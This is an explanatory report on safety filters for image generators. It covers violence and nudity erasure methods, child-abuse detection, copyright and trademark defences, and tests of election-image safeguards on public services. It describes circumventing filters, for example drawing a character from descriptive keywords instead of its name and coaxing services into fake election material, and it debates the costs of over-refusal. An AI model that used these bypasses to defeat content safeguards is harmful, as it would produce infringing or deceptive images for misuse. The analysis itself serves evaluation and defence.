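SafeGen is a nudity safeguard, but the appendix shows that Yuan and colleagues also trained separate versions of it on violent, political and disturbing content. The version trained on violence had almost no effect on violence. Only the sexual result appears to come from the original published weights.

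Poor tuning is the more plausible explanation, because Xinfeng Li and colleagues chose SafeGen's settings for nudity. Unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely, because Li was first author on *SafeGen* and joint first author on the PromptGuard paper.

On the same violent prompts, SLD at Max cut the share of images that the classifier flagged as harmful by about two-thirds, and UCE, a concept-erasure method that edits how the image network processes text, lowered it to 8.17%. The prompts themselves were therefore not unusually hard to defend against. Both methods work from a written description of the harm, while SafeGen learns only from images. This suggests that words like "violence" and "blood" capture the category better than any visual pattern SafeGen could learn from its training images.

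### Why violence is harder to define and remove

Yuan and colleagues define violent content to cover harm to people, animals and objects, including blood, fights, burning, hanging, weapons and war. A burning building and a stabbing look very different. SafeGen learns to replace a recurring visual pattern with a mosaic, which is much harder when the training images share no such pattern.

Most of these elements also appear in harmless pictures. Cooks use knives, surgeons work with blood, and judo students throw each other to the floor. An exposed body is usually enough for a picture to count as nudity, but whether a picture of a knife counts as violent depends on what someone is doing with it. A safeguard would ruin pictures of cooking if it corrupted every knife, but it would miss many stabbings if it ignored them.

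Violent content has no obvious replacement either. A safeguard can add clothes to a naked figure and keep the rest of the scene, but it can't remove the weapons, injuries and fighting from a battle and still show a battle. Kil and colleagues' guidance method uses several safe alternatives for the single category of violence.

Even measuring violence is difficult. For images generated without a safeguard, Yuan and colleagues' two judges gave harmful rates of 71.17% and 72.17% on sexual prompts, but 30.00% and 43.67% on violent ones. The gap for violence means that the judges disagreed on many violent pictures, though the similar totals for sexual prompts don't prove that they agreed on each sexual one. Because of this disagreement on violence, a safeguard trained or tuned with one judge could score poorly with the other.

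### Extending the text-encoder method to violence and hate

DES did much better than SafeGen when Ahn and Jung, who developed DES, extended it. They added 8,931 pairs of prompts about violence and illegal activity to the training data and replaced the word "nudity" in the third loss with "nudity, blood, politics". On I2P prompts, the harmful rate for violence fell from 41.93% to 4.23%, and the average over six harms fell from 30.06% to 1.88%.

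DES trains a single set of encoder weights on all the pairs together, so this is useful evidence on whether one trained safeguard can cover several harms at once. Hate, self-harm, harassment and shocking content also declined sharply, although none of the added pairs came from those categories. But the published comparison leaves out sexual prompts, so it doesn't show whether the broader training weakened DES's original protection. That gap is important because SLD lost much of its effect on explicit sexual prompts when its keyword list covered every harm.

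The broader version also degraded harmless images more. Its FID was 19.10, compared with 15.44 for the nudity-only version and 16.57 for the unmodified model. All the results for the six harms come from Q16, a classifier that can misclassify meaningless images as safe. Ahn and Jung's paper gives no results for borderline prompts such as boxing matches, where a safeguard against violence is most likely to go wrong.

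*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) found that even the nudity-only version of DES made images match their prompts less well. The TIFA benchmark measures this with questions about details in the prompt, such as the number or colour of objects. The share of correct answers fell from 76.3% for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 71.6% with DES, and from 84.1% to 71.1% for food prompts. FID improved in the same comparison, so it did not reveal the decline.

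Yousaf and colleagues trace the damage to harmless prompts that crowd together in the encoder's vector space. They measure the spread of B prompt vectors as

S = (1/B) Σ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖²

where zᵢ is the vector for prompt i, scaled to length 1, and z̄ is the average vector. DES reduced the spread to 80% of its original value, and to 68% for food prompts. It also changed which prompts were one another's nearest neighbours. When prompts with different details have more similar vectors, the image network has less information for telling them apart.

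The safeguard SAGE adds two losses to DES. One penalises any reduction in spread, and the other preserves the similarities between each prompt and its 15 nearest neighbours. SAGE raised the TIFA score to 75.4%, and its average harmful rate on five sets of sexual prompts was 1.2%, compared with 1.0% for DES. The spread loss alone raised the TIFA score to 74.5%, which supports the explanation that crowding caused much of the damage.

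Yousaf and colleagues then trained SAGE on the same additional harms as DES and ran DES again for comparison.

| Harmful rate on I2P (%) | Violence | Illegal activity | Hate | Self-harm | Harassment | Shocking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 41.9 | 19.4 | 20.4 | 35.8 | 21.5 | 41.4 | 30.1 |
| DES, new run | 3.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| SAGE | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.4 |

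SAGE had a lower rate than DES for every harm, but its lead is small. Ahn and Jung originally reported an average of 1.88% for DES, so the size of the lead depends partly on which DES run is used. More importantly, both methods removed about nine-tenths of the violent pictures that Q16 detected.

It is less clear that the broader version of SAGE still follows prompts well. Its CLIP score on harmless prompts was 24.9, compared with 26.4 for the nudity-only version and 26.5 for the unmodified model. Yousaf and colleagues argue that CLIP scores fail to capture this kind of damage, but they report no other measure of quality for the broader version. Covering violence and hate therefore seems to reduce quality more than covering nudity alone, and the true loss could be larger than the CLIP score indicates.

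SAGE also works less well on a newer model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, where its average harmful rate for sexual prompts was 12.2%. Like DES, it requires the developer to name each unwanted concept in advance. Yousaf and colleagues warn that suppressing one harm could amplify another.

### Child sexual abuse material

The main reasons for a dedicated detector for child sexual abuse material are the law and the severity of the harm. Possessing this material is a crime in most countries, so an ordinary developer cannot collect examples to train a safeguard the way Li and colleagues collected nude images. In the United States, online services that find this material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC).

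OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for outside developers, recommends two kinds of tool. Hash matching computes a digital fingerprint of each image and compares it with fingerprints that organisations such as NCMEC provide for known abuse material. This works for training data and user uploads, but it generally can't recognise an image that a model has just created. Classifiers can check new images because they estimate whether an image is likely to be abusive. Thorn, a child-safety organisation, offers a classifier for training data, user inputs and generated images. Google's gives each image a priority for review.

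OpenAI's safeguards include a general-purpose model, Safety Reasoner, which reads a written policy and judges whether content complies with it. OpenAI trained it to match the decisions of human experts. The company can change the policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. This flexibility is valuable for violence, where a company may need to revise its rules as difficult cases appear. It matters less for child sexual abuse material, because the law largely fixes what a detector has to find. The checks can also take a lot of computing power. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total.

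## Defences for copyrighted characters and trademarks

Copyright infringement depends on ownership and permission, so one drawing of Spider-Man can infringe while an identical one is lawful. Each protected work is also a separate target, so a safeguard that suppresses Mario doesn't stop a model from generating Pikachu. Most of the defences below can help only after a developer has identified which protected work a prompt might reproduce.

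### The legal standard

He, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* that courts in many countries ask whether two works are substantially similar. For characters, the law protects a combination of distinctive features in any pose or setting, so checking for near-copies of training images isn't enough. Small details can also matter, and which ones do changes as copyrights expire. When the study came out, the original Mickey Mouse of *Steamboat Willie* was in the public domain in the United States, but the later version with white gloves was not.

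A Chinese court has held an image service liable for generating the character Ultraman. In the United States, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney. In September 2026 the two sides were still exchanging evidence, and a magistrate judge approved a procedure for Midjourney to hand over the training data for versions 4 to 8 of its model, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). Midjourney has tried to narrow the case by citing a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limited internet providers' liability for infringement by their customers. The studios answer that the ruling still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

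In practice, a safeguard must prevent images that are substantially similar to a protected work, whatever words the user typed. Doing so might also help a company defend its training on copyrighted images. He and colleagues note that US fair-use doctrine might allow such training if the developer prevents substantially similar output, although the question is far from settled.

### Characters that appear without being named

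He and colleagues tested 50 popular characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu. They used two measures:

DETECT = the number of characters C for which d(C, image) = 1

CONS = the average of c(traits of C, image) over all 50 characters

Here d is 1 if GPT-4V, a vision-language model, recognises the character in the picture, and 0 otherwise. A lower DETECT means better protection. CONS measures how faithfully the pictures follow the request. For each character the researchers wrote a general description, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse, and c is the probability that another model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture fits that description. GPT-4V agreed with the majority of six human annotators on 82.5% of 200 test images, so small differences in DETECT should be treated with some caution.

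Playground v2.5, an open model, produced about 30 of the 50 characters when prompted with their names, and about 24 when prompted with 60-word descriptions that left out the names. Five well-chosen keywords worked almost as well as the descriptions, and 20 worked better. The most effective keywords were usually those that appeared most often alongside the character's name in LAION, a large collection of captioned web images. The keywords "videogame, plumber" alone consistently produced Mario.

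DALL·E 3, then OpenAI's image generator, refused prompts that named characters but accepted some that only described them. Misspelling a name works less well, because the open models usually failed to draw the character from the misspelling. Ordinary descriptions are therefore the bigger gap in a list of banned names, and a user may write one without having any character in mind.

### Why rewriting and negative prompts work better together

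DALL·E 3 also used a language model to rewrite prompts in more generic terms. He et al. imitated this step with GPT-4 and combined it with negative prompts, which specify what the image model should avoid. The table gives averages over three runs on Playground v2.5.

| Negative prompt | DETECT, name as prompt | CONS, name as prompt | DETECT, rewritten prompt | CONS, rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
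| None | 30.33 | 0.75 | 14.33 | 0.80 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.33 | 0.74 | 17.33 | 0.80 |
| Character's name | 23.67 | 0.76 | 7.67 | 0.81 |
| Name and ten keywords | 20.67 | 0.72 | 4.33 | 0.81 |

Rewriting alone roughly halved the number of characters, while rewriting with the fullest negative prompt cut it by 86%. If the two methods worked independently, their separate effects would multiply to leave about 9.8 characters, but only 4.3 remained, so each method seems to make up for weaknesses in the other.

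Rewriting a prompt to remove a character's name tends to leave in other details that identify the character. GPT-4's rewrite of "Mario" dropped the name but kept the red shirt, blue overalls, bushy moustache and red cap. Rewritten prompts that still produced the character contained an average of 0.667 of its top five LAION keywords, compared with 0.387 for those that didn't. A negative prompt can steer the model away from these remaining details.

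Negative prompts have trouble when the user's prompt contains the same name. In the usual implementation, the negative prompt n takes the place of the blank prompt in classifier-free guidance:

guided prediction = ε(z, n) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, n)]

If both prompts are "Mario", the bracket is zero, leaving ε(z, c), the ordinary prediction for Mario. If the user's prompt becomes "a cheerful plumber", the bracket contains whatever distinguishes a cheerful plumber from Mario, and the guidance weight s amplifies it.

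The phrase "copyrighted character" is the closest thing here to a general-purpose safeguard, but using it as the negative prompt had no benefit. The negative prompt had to contain something specific to the character. He et al. assume that the company can already identify which character a user is requesting, directly or indirectly, and they outline two ways to do so. In a real service, the protection would be limited by how well the company identifies the character.

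The combined method also worked on other models. It reduced the count from 33 to 1.67 on SDXL, from 33.67 to 2 on DeepFloyd IF and from 24.67 to 4.67 on PixArt-α. It worked less well on the video generator VideoFusion, where the count fell from 28.33 to 11.33.

### Telling the model to be original

Sarna, Li and von Gablenz (2025), in *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*, used the same 50 characters to test whether extra instructions help. Their "task instruction" tells the model to turn the character into an original creation with new shapes, colours and clothing. Their "chain-of-thought" prompt lists steps, ending with a check that the finished image is legally distinct. People who knew the characters judged the results. In this study, prompt rewriting replaced the character's name with ten keywords, and the negative prompt was the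 name itself.

| Infringing images (%) | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | PixArt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 68 | 78 | 66 |
| Name, chain of thought | 38 | 80 | 62 |
| Name, task instruction | 6 | 72 | 60 |
| Name, negative prompt | 12 | 16 | 44 |
| Rewritten | 12 | 38 | 32 |
| Rewritten, negative prompt | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Rewritten, negative prompt, chain of thought | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Rewritten, negative prompt, task instruction | 0 | 4 | 4 |

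On the two stronger models, instructions alone barely helped. This isn't surprising, because a diffusion model can't follow a list of steps or check its finished picture, so the instructions just act as more description. Sarna and colleagues suspect that most of the effect came from the words about shapes, colours and clothing. They chose the wording after comparing several versions on Stable Diffusion 2, which may partly explain the large effect on that model.

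The results confirm that rewriting and negative prompts work better together than either does alone. It is less certain that adding instructions helps much, because the fall from 10% to 2% on Stable Diffusion 3 represents four characters, at two percentage points each. Some characters still appeared, including a recognisable Groot that PixArt generated even with the negative prompt and the task instruction.

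Some of the apparent protection also came from failed images. For some characters, the negative prompt made Stable Diffusion 3 return only an empty background, which doesn't infringe any copyright or trademark. The guidance formula suggests that this happens because subtracting the negative prompt "Mario" from the prompt "Generate an image using the character description Mario" leaves hardly anything to draw.

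### Judging the picture instead of the prompt

Since the legal standard concerns the picture, a safeguard could compare the picture directly with the protected work. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CopyJudge*, based such a comparison on a test from US software cases:

1. **Abstraction.** A vision-language model describes the composition, colours, themes and other elements of the generated picture and the protected one.
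2. **Filtration.** A second model removes elements that copyright doesn't protect, such as generic ideas, common patterns and material in the public domain.
3. **Comparison.** Three models each give a similarity score from 0 to 1, with a confidence level and reasons. They read one another's answers and can revise their own for up to five rounds, until their scores are close. A final model then combines the answers into one score.

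The models, all GPT-4o by default, also receive a few image pairs scored by people. An image counts as infringing if its final score exceeds a threshold.

Liu and colleagues tested CopyJudge on ten cartoon characters and ten artworks, with 60 images for each group. CopyJudge classified 91.7% of the character images correctly. The detector that did best on a general image-copying benchmark, where it scored 79.9% to CopyJudge's 75.7%, scored only 61.7% on the character images. Detectors built to find copied images seem to struggle with a familiar character in a new pose. But 60 images is a small test, and the researchers picked the threshold that gave each method its best F1 score, a combined measure of false alarms and misses.

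CopyJudge can also repair a picture in two ways. In prompt control, a vision-language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt based on the judge's reasons until the score is low enough. Latent control keeps the prompt the same and uses reinforcement learning to search for different starting noise. The reward is −log(score), so lowering the score from 0.81 to 0.35 raises the reward from 0.21 to 1.05.

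| Mean infringement score | Named characters, Stable Diffusion 2 | Named artworks, Stable Diffusion 2 | Described characters, DALL·E 3 | Described artworks, DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.783 | 0.697 |
| Negative prompt | 0.597 | 0.616 | 0.710 | 0.689 |
| Latent control | 0.673 | 0.665 | – | – |
| Prompt control | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.547 | 0.431 |
| Both controls | 0.350 | 0.353 | – | – |

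Latent control reduced the score less than prompt control did, but it kept the picture close to the request. With latent control, the CLIP score for named characters rose slightly from 32.39 to 33.19, while prompt control lowered it to 29.48. Latent control wasn't an option for DALL·E 3, which doesn't let users set the starting noise. DALL·E 3 doesn't accept negative prompts either, so the researchers had to add "without" and the name of the work to the main prompt, a poor substitute.

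The main weakness of this evidence is that CopyJudge both guided the repairs and graded them. A procedure that keeps revising pictures until they pass CopyJudge will score well on CopyJudge. Human ratings of the repaired pictures would be a better test.

### Lawful look-alikes

Other experiments suggest that vision-language models too readily classify images as infringing. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?*, collected 200 images for each of five characters: Spider-Man, Batman, Iron Man, Superman and Super Mario. Some images clearly showed the character, while others were look-alikes that the researchers made with negative prompts and that human annotators judged not to be the character.

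Seven models caught nearly all the infringing images in most tests, but they also flagged many look-alikes. Claude 3.5, without any example images, caught every infringing image of all five characters. Its precision, the share of flagged images that really infringed, was 0.51 for Batman and 0.64 for Super Mario. Infringing images made up 51% and 64% of those two sets, so flagging every picture would have given the same result. Showing it examples first raised its average precision across the five characters only from 0.51 to 0.58. (GPT-4o's reported precision for Batman, 0.37, is lower than even flagging everything would give, so that figure is probably an error.)

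These models are old, and newer ones may do better, but the difference from CopyJudge's 91.7% probably has more to do with the test. CopyJudge had the protected picture for comparison and a tuned threshold, while Xu and colleagues deliberately included difficult look-alikes. A company that refused every flagged picture would also refuse many original superheroes. Using the judge to trigger a revision would do less harm, because a mistaken revision still leaves the user with a picture.

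### One prompt through the whole process

A user can ask for "a video-game plumber with a red cap, a moustache and blue overalls" without naming the character. A name filter wouldn't block this prompt, and adding more names to the filter wouldn't help.

Next, the service has to guess which character the description might produce. It could use a language model or compare the prompt's text vector with those of known characters. If the guess is Mario, the service can rewrite the prompt as, say, "a cheerful plumber in a green jacket, in the style of a platform game" and put "Mario, red cap, blue overalls" in the negative prompt. In He and colleagues' experiments, adding the character's name to the negative prompt more than halved the number of characters produced from long descriptions, even when the prompt wasn't rewritten.

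The model then draws a picture, and the similarity judge compares it with a reference image of Mario. Plumbers, moustaches and overalls are generic, so the filtration step should discard them. The judge should flag the picture if it combines them with Mario's particular face, proportions and lettered cap. The rewriting model then uses the judge's reasons to decide what to change, and the service tries again. The judge can therefore catch resemblances that the rewriting missed, and it can pass a plumber who doesn't otherwise resemble Mario.

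But the judge still needs the right work for comparison. If the earlier step fails to identify Mario, the service could search a library of protected images for the closest match, but the library would have to include him. Including Nintendo's characters is feasible, but including an independent illustrator's is much less so. He et al. tested only popular characters and left less popular ones to future work.

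### Trademarks and the shape of a product

A trademark identifies who makes a product. Removing a trademark is in one respect harder than removing a character, because the user usually still wants the product. Malarz, Manjak and colleagues (2025) call this task unbranding in *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING*. For example, a request for a sports shoe should give a realistic shoe without a recognisable brand.

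Removing the logo may not be enough to hide a brand, because trade dress, the distinctive look of a product, can also identify it, as the Coca-Cola bottle does. Malarz and colleagues removed the logos from 99 generated pictures of BMWs, and a vision-language model still identified the brand in every one from the car's front grille and silhouette.

The benchmark has 1,759 prompts for 12 brands. Some name the brand, while others only hint at it, for example by asking for a "German car". The average share of pictures with a recognisable target brand rose from 49% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 62% on SDXL and about 75% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Older models offered some accidental protection because they drew logos badly. These figures are approximate, since the judge also detected a brand in 21% of unbranded test images.

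Malarz and colleagues trained existing erasure methods separately for each brand and combined two results into one score:

U = 0.5 · S + 0.5 · (1 − B)

B is the share of pictures in which the judge still recognises the brand, and S is how similar the picture is to the original, ignoring the branding. The concept-erasure method UCE scored highest, with 67% on SDXL. It left the brand recognisable in 32% of pictures and had a similarity of 66%. Another method scored 50% even though it destroyed the pictures, because it removed every brand.

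A more serious problem is that an unmodified SDXL would score higher than any of the defences. Its similarity would be 100%, because its pictures wouldn't change, and its B would be about 58%, which gives a score of 71%. B and S are therefore more informative separately. They support the researchers' conclusion that the methods they tested either leave too many brands or change the picture too much.

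Kil and colleagues report much better results for their region-by-region guidance on four of these brands, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and prompts that name the brand. The share of acceptable pictures was 10.8% without a safeguard, 62.4% with SAFREE, 92.9% with UCE and 98.3% with their own method. Part of the difference comes from their measure, which they also used for harmful content and which doesn't require the picture to resemble the one the model would have drawn without the safeguard. This standard is reasonable for someone who just wants a car, but too lenient for a company worried about trade dress, because a partly recognisable BMW still counts as a success.

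## Political images and tests of public image services

Unlike safeguards against copyright infringement, which can compare each picture with a known work, safeguards against political content have no equivalent reference. Researchers, companies and lawmakers also mean quite different things by "political".

### What counts as political

T2I-RiskyPrompt's political category is broad enough to include an official portrait. *PC²* (Choi, Seo and colleagues, 2026) defines political images more narrowly, as real public figures in misleading, fabricated or controversial scenes. An image of a president waving al-Qaeda's flag meets that definition, but one of the same president waving the national flag doesn't. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tests for false evidence about elections. Much of that evidence shows nobody famous, as in an image of an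 unknown person stuffing ballots into a drop box.

OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* prohibits generating or distributing "scaled" messages, including visual ones, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Because the rule bans a use rather than a type of picture, an accurate and flattering portrait of a senator could break it if a campaign used the portrait in mass messaging.

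These definitions call for different safeguards. A filter that matches politicians' names can block a request for the official portrait, but not a request for a stranger at a drop box, which contains no name. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a nonprofit, found this gap when it tested 40 prompts about the US presidential election on Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator. The tools produced election disinformation in 41% of cases. All four produced some false voting scenes, but only some produced false pictures of the candidates.

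In forged documents, such as a fake government memo, the deception is in the words and letterhead, so a classifier has to read the document in the image to recognise the problem. Developers who want to cover "politics" may need to handle faces, scenes and documents separately. This variety might be one reason politics was the weakest category for PromptGuard's four joined soft prompts.

Choi and colleagues also found that image filters miss politically sensitive scenes because the sensitivity comes from the relation between a person and a setting, not from either one alone.

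### Why a general rule is hard to state

Politicians now publish a lot of AI-generated imagery, and most of it is not meant to fool anyone. According to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026), Brad Raffensperger, a candidate for governor of Georgia, ran ads showing his primary opponents firing guns into the air and fighting with padded poles. In Texas, Jasmine Crockett posted an AI video of herself, Donald Trump and others as babies. But Crockett also used AI to make the crowd in one of her ads look bigger, and a viewer could easily mistake that image for a real photograph.

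A filter could perhaps separate the babies from the crowd by checking whether the picture looks real, but a realistic image can also be used honestly. A newspaper might print a clearly labelled picture of a stuffed ballot box beside an article explaining that the event never happened. Someone else could post the same picture as proof that it did. The two uses differ in the caption, the label and the account that posts the picture, none of which exists when the image service has to decide whether to make it.

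The law also varies by state. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) counted 29 US states with election deepfake laws in effect. Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a set number of days before an election, and Maryland bans them all year. The other states require campaigns to disclose AI in political ads, and a few, including Colorado and Utah, also require details such as who made the deepfake and when. Courts struck down the laws in California and Hawaii on free-speech grounds, and Congress has set no national standard. An image that is unlawful in Texas just before an election might be lawful there months earlier, or in another state if it carries a disclosure label.

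The differences are larger between countries. A slogan claiming a disputed territory such as Crimea or Kashmir may be the official position in one country and a provocation in another. A company that applies one rule worldwide has to either pick a side or block the slogan for everybody.

### The Brennan Center's tests

The Brennan Center ran the fullest recent tests of political safeguards on public services. Its researchers worked from February to August 2026 and repeated the image tests in October, shortly before the US midterm elections on 3 November. Lawrence Norden, one of the study's seven authors, explained the design to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.

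The researchers started from false claims that recur at every election, such as rigged voting machines, untrustworthy mail ballots and ballots that appear after the polls close. They asked chatbots to write a hundred prompts for images that would seem to support these claims. Most refused because the request would spread disinformation, but Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote the prompts. The researchers then gave prompts to the image tools and examined the results.

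All six image generators produced fake election material in the spring, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). The results included the drop-box scene, a forged federal memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible, and an invented raid on people registering voters. Norden said that the tools often added convincing details nobody had asked for, including government seals and real officials.

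The same chatbots did far better with text. When the researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories, all six chatbots tested this way disputed every false claim, even under repeated questioning. The companies had evidently trained or instructed their chatbots to handle these subjects, but the same caution did not extend to images.

In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) describes what changed when the researchers reran the image prompts.

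| Service | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasional realistic fakes | Cartoon illustrations only |
| Gemini | Visible watermark on images | No visible watermark, and more realistic images |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made one, with some garbled text |
| The other three | Produced fake election material | Little change |

OpenAI was the company whose safeguards improved. In the spring, they differed between versions of ChatGPT. The slower version would make a fake Homeland Security memo only if it was marked as fictional, while the fast version would make one without the label. By October, the slower version refused to make the memo at all, and the fast version drew it as a cartoon.

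Several services also partially refused requests, drawing most of a scene but leaving out the incriminating detail. Runway, for example, showed someone tampering with mail but replaced the ballots with ordinary letters. Ahmed considers such substitutions too easy to reverse and suggests that an outright refusal is sometimes better.

### What a few prompts can establish

The spring test firmly supports the claim that none of the six services reliably blocked false election images, since one realistic fake is enough to prove that a safeguard can fail. It is much less clear how often the safeguards failed, because Ahmed and Norden describe outcomes but give no success rate for each service. Norden says only that every tool made "at least a decent number" of deceptive items.

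The comparison between rounds needs more caution. Image generators and the language models in front of them behave partly at random, so the same prompt can fail one day and work the next. If Meta AI complied with the executive-order prompt half of the time in both months, there would be a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) that one attempt in April failed and one in October succeeded, without any change in the safeguard. With ten attempts in each month, the chance of ten refusals followed by ten successes would be about one in a million. ChatGPT's switch to cartoons is better evidence of a real change, since Ahmed reports it as consistent across the election-fraud prompts.

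*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, the Brennan Center's own account (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026), has a title that overstates these results. Two of the six services became easier to misuse, and Gemini changed mainly in how it labelled images and how realistic they were, not in which requests it fulfilled. Gemini's images also still carried an invisible watermark.

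Larger samples would help only up to a point. If a service blocked all of a hundred prompts, its true failure rate on similar prompts could still be about 3%, because a service with that rate would pass such a test around one time in twenty. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's 41% figure comes from 160 combinations of prompt and tool, so its margin of error is about eight percentage points even under ideal assumptions. AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* describes tests of three image generators on candidates in the 2024 European election and says that a perfect audit would be impossible.

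These prompts all ask for deceptive images, so even a larger set of them could not measure how often a safeguard blocks legitimate requests. A service that refused every request containing the word "ballot" would get a perfect result. A fair comparison would add requests for voting guides, editorial cartoons and classroom illustrations, and count how many of those the service wrongly refused. The tests also don't measure how many voters see such images or whether the images change anyone's mind.

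### From banning public figures to an opt-out

Limits on named people used to be the main political safeguard. In its plan for the 2024 elections, OpenAI (2024) wrote that its image generator DALL·E would decline requests for images of real people, including candidates. Michigan Public (2024) reported in August that ChatGPT Plus also refused a request for an image of ballot drop-box stuffing because it could appear to depict election fraud.

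OpenAI dropped its general ban on images of real people in 2025, when it released a new image model. Public figures who don't want to appear now have to fill in an opt-out form. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, argued that employees of an AI company should not decide what people may create.

Later that year, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested six image and video generators by prompting them to show fifteen politicians, technology executives and other public figures at a protest. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reports how the main services responded.

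| Service, October 2025 | Public figures it would show at a protest |
|---|---|
| Grok | All fifteen |
| Meta AI | All except Taylor Swift |
| ChatGPT | About half, including JD Vance and Kamala Harris |
| Gemini | Several, including Joe Biden and Trump, after a recent change of policy |
| Sora (OpenAI's video app) | Only people who had opted in |

OpenAI thus ran opposite rules at the same time, an opt-out for pictures and an opt-in for video. It justified the difference by the greater realism of video and audio. Grok and Meta AI accepted requests for images of Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York, but neither produced a recognisable likeness. The test scene, a politician at a protest, was fairly mild and may be entirely harmless, so a refusal isn't necessarily the better answer.

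The looser rules were not limited to politics. CJR also found that Grok let users create sexually explicit images.

### What companies publish about elections

Published election rules contain little that is specific to image generators. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compared the companies' statements in June.

OpenAI's rules were the most specific. Besides the ban on scaled campaign messages, the company refuses political advertising and has a team that investigates influence operations. Its rules are not entirely consistent, because the formal policy bans any use for political campaigning while the election statement seems to allow campaigns some uses. OpenAI says it limits campaign uses so that the public and governments have time to adapt to AI.

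Google's election page covers deceptive advertising, manipulated media on YouTube and a tool that helps politicians find fake videos of themselves. It does not explain what Gemini or Google's other generators will refuse to make. Meta describes how it labels AI content on Facebook and Instagram but does not describe safeguards in Meta AI, although the licence for its Llama models prohibits creating disinformation. Microsoft had not updated its commitments from the previous election. xAI had no clear election policy, which is consistent with Grok's response to the Brennan Center that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities.

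Four or five companies are too few to show that explicit rules work, although the company with the most detailed rules was also the one that improved. ChatGPT produced some realistic fakes in the spring, even though OpenAI's usage policies already prohibited election interference.

Google and OpenAI rely heavily on provenance, meaning a record of where a picture came from. Google's SynthID hides an invisible watermark in the pixels, and C2PA is an industry standard for attaching a file's history as metadata. OpenAI uses both and has previewed a public tool that checks pictures for them. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* says that such tools "aren't a complete solution". A picture may have lost its watermark or metadata by the time a voter sees it.

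Chatbots have also been slow to use the marks. In the Brennan Center's study, most of them judged AI-generated images authentic, including some they had made themselves. A California law that took effect in August requires companies to put provenance data into generated images and to offer free detection tools. Norden said Gemini did better after that because it checked the metadata, but it was the only chatbot to do so. The law doesn't require one company's tool to read another company's marks.

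### Should services filter political images more strictly?

Ahmed argues that companies should treat elections as a sensitive category, as they already do with some other subjects. A false picture of ballot fraud can spread in the last days of a campaign, when fact-checkers have little time to debunk it. In the Brennan Center's regular surveys, about 30% of election officials report threats, abuse or harassment connected with their work, and Norden attributes part of the hostility to false claims about elections. Refusing to generate a forged government memo seems to do little harm by comparison, because few people have an honest need for a realistic one without a label.

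The case against strict filtering is strongest for pictures of public figures. Mocking politicians is an old and legitimate part of politics, and a service that refuses every image of a president also blocks legitimate uses by cartoonists and history teachers. A broad filter would also block harmless voting scenes that news outlets use, such as the labelled, AI-generated picture of an election worker preparing a ballot scanner in the EconoTimes article on the Brennan Center's findings.

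Filtering can also be unfair without anyone intending it. When ChatGPT draws only half of a list of public figures, the omitted half may suspect political bias. If public figures can opt out, who gets drawn depends on who has filled in the form. Companies also have a reason to refuse less. Bernard notes that AI companies already face accusations of bias against conservatives, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic count refusals to discuss some political topics as a sign of bias in their chatbots.

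It is unclear how much harm the images do. According to CJR's article, deepfakes did not play a large role in the 2024 election, despite widespread fears. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* cites a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people worried about AI-generated fake content, but this isn't evidence that such content affects voters. False claims also spread well without AI. NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, had recorded 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms by 26 October, but its count does not establish how many involved AI. However, the 2024 experience may be a poor guide, since newer tools render text and official letterheads far more convincingly.

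The court rulings against California and Hawaii don't resolve the dispute for companies, because the First Amendment limits what governments can prohibit. A private service can still refuse any request.

ChatGPT's October behaviour is a reasonable compromise for election scenes. A cartoon of a stuffed ballot box still works for satire or a lesson about election myths, and hardly anyone would accept it as proof of fraud. However, it does not help people who want a realistic image for an honest purpose, such as a news illustration. For forged documents, the outright refusal that ChatGPT's slower version gave is probably justified. For public figures, banning realistic false scenes would preserve more satire than banning names, but it requires a safeguard that can judge what the person in the picture is doing.

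## Harms a safeguard was not built for

The strongest argument for a general-purpose safeguard is that nobody can list every harm in advance. A developer who trains a separate defence for each category has none for a category that appears later, but a general-purpose safeguard might still catch it.

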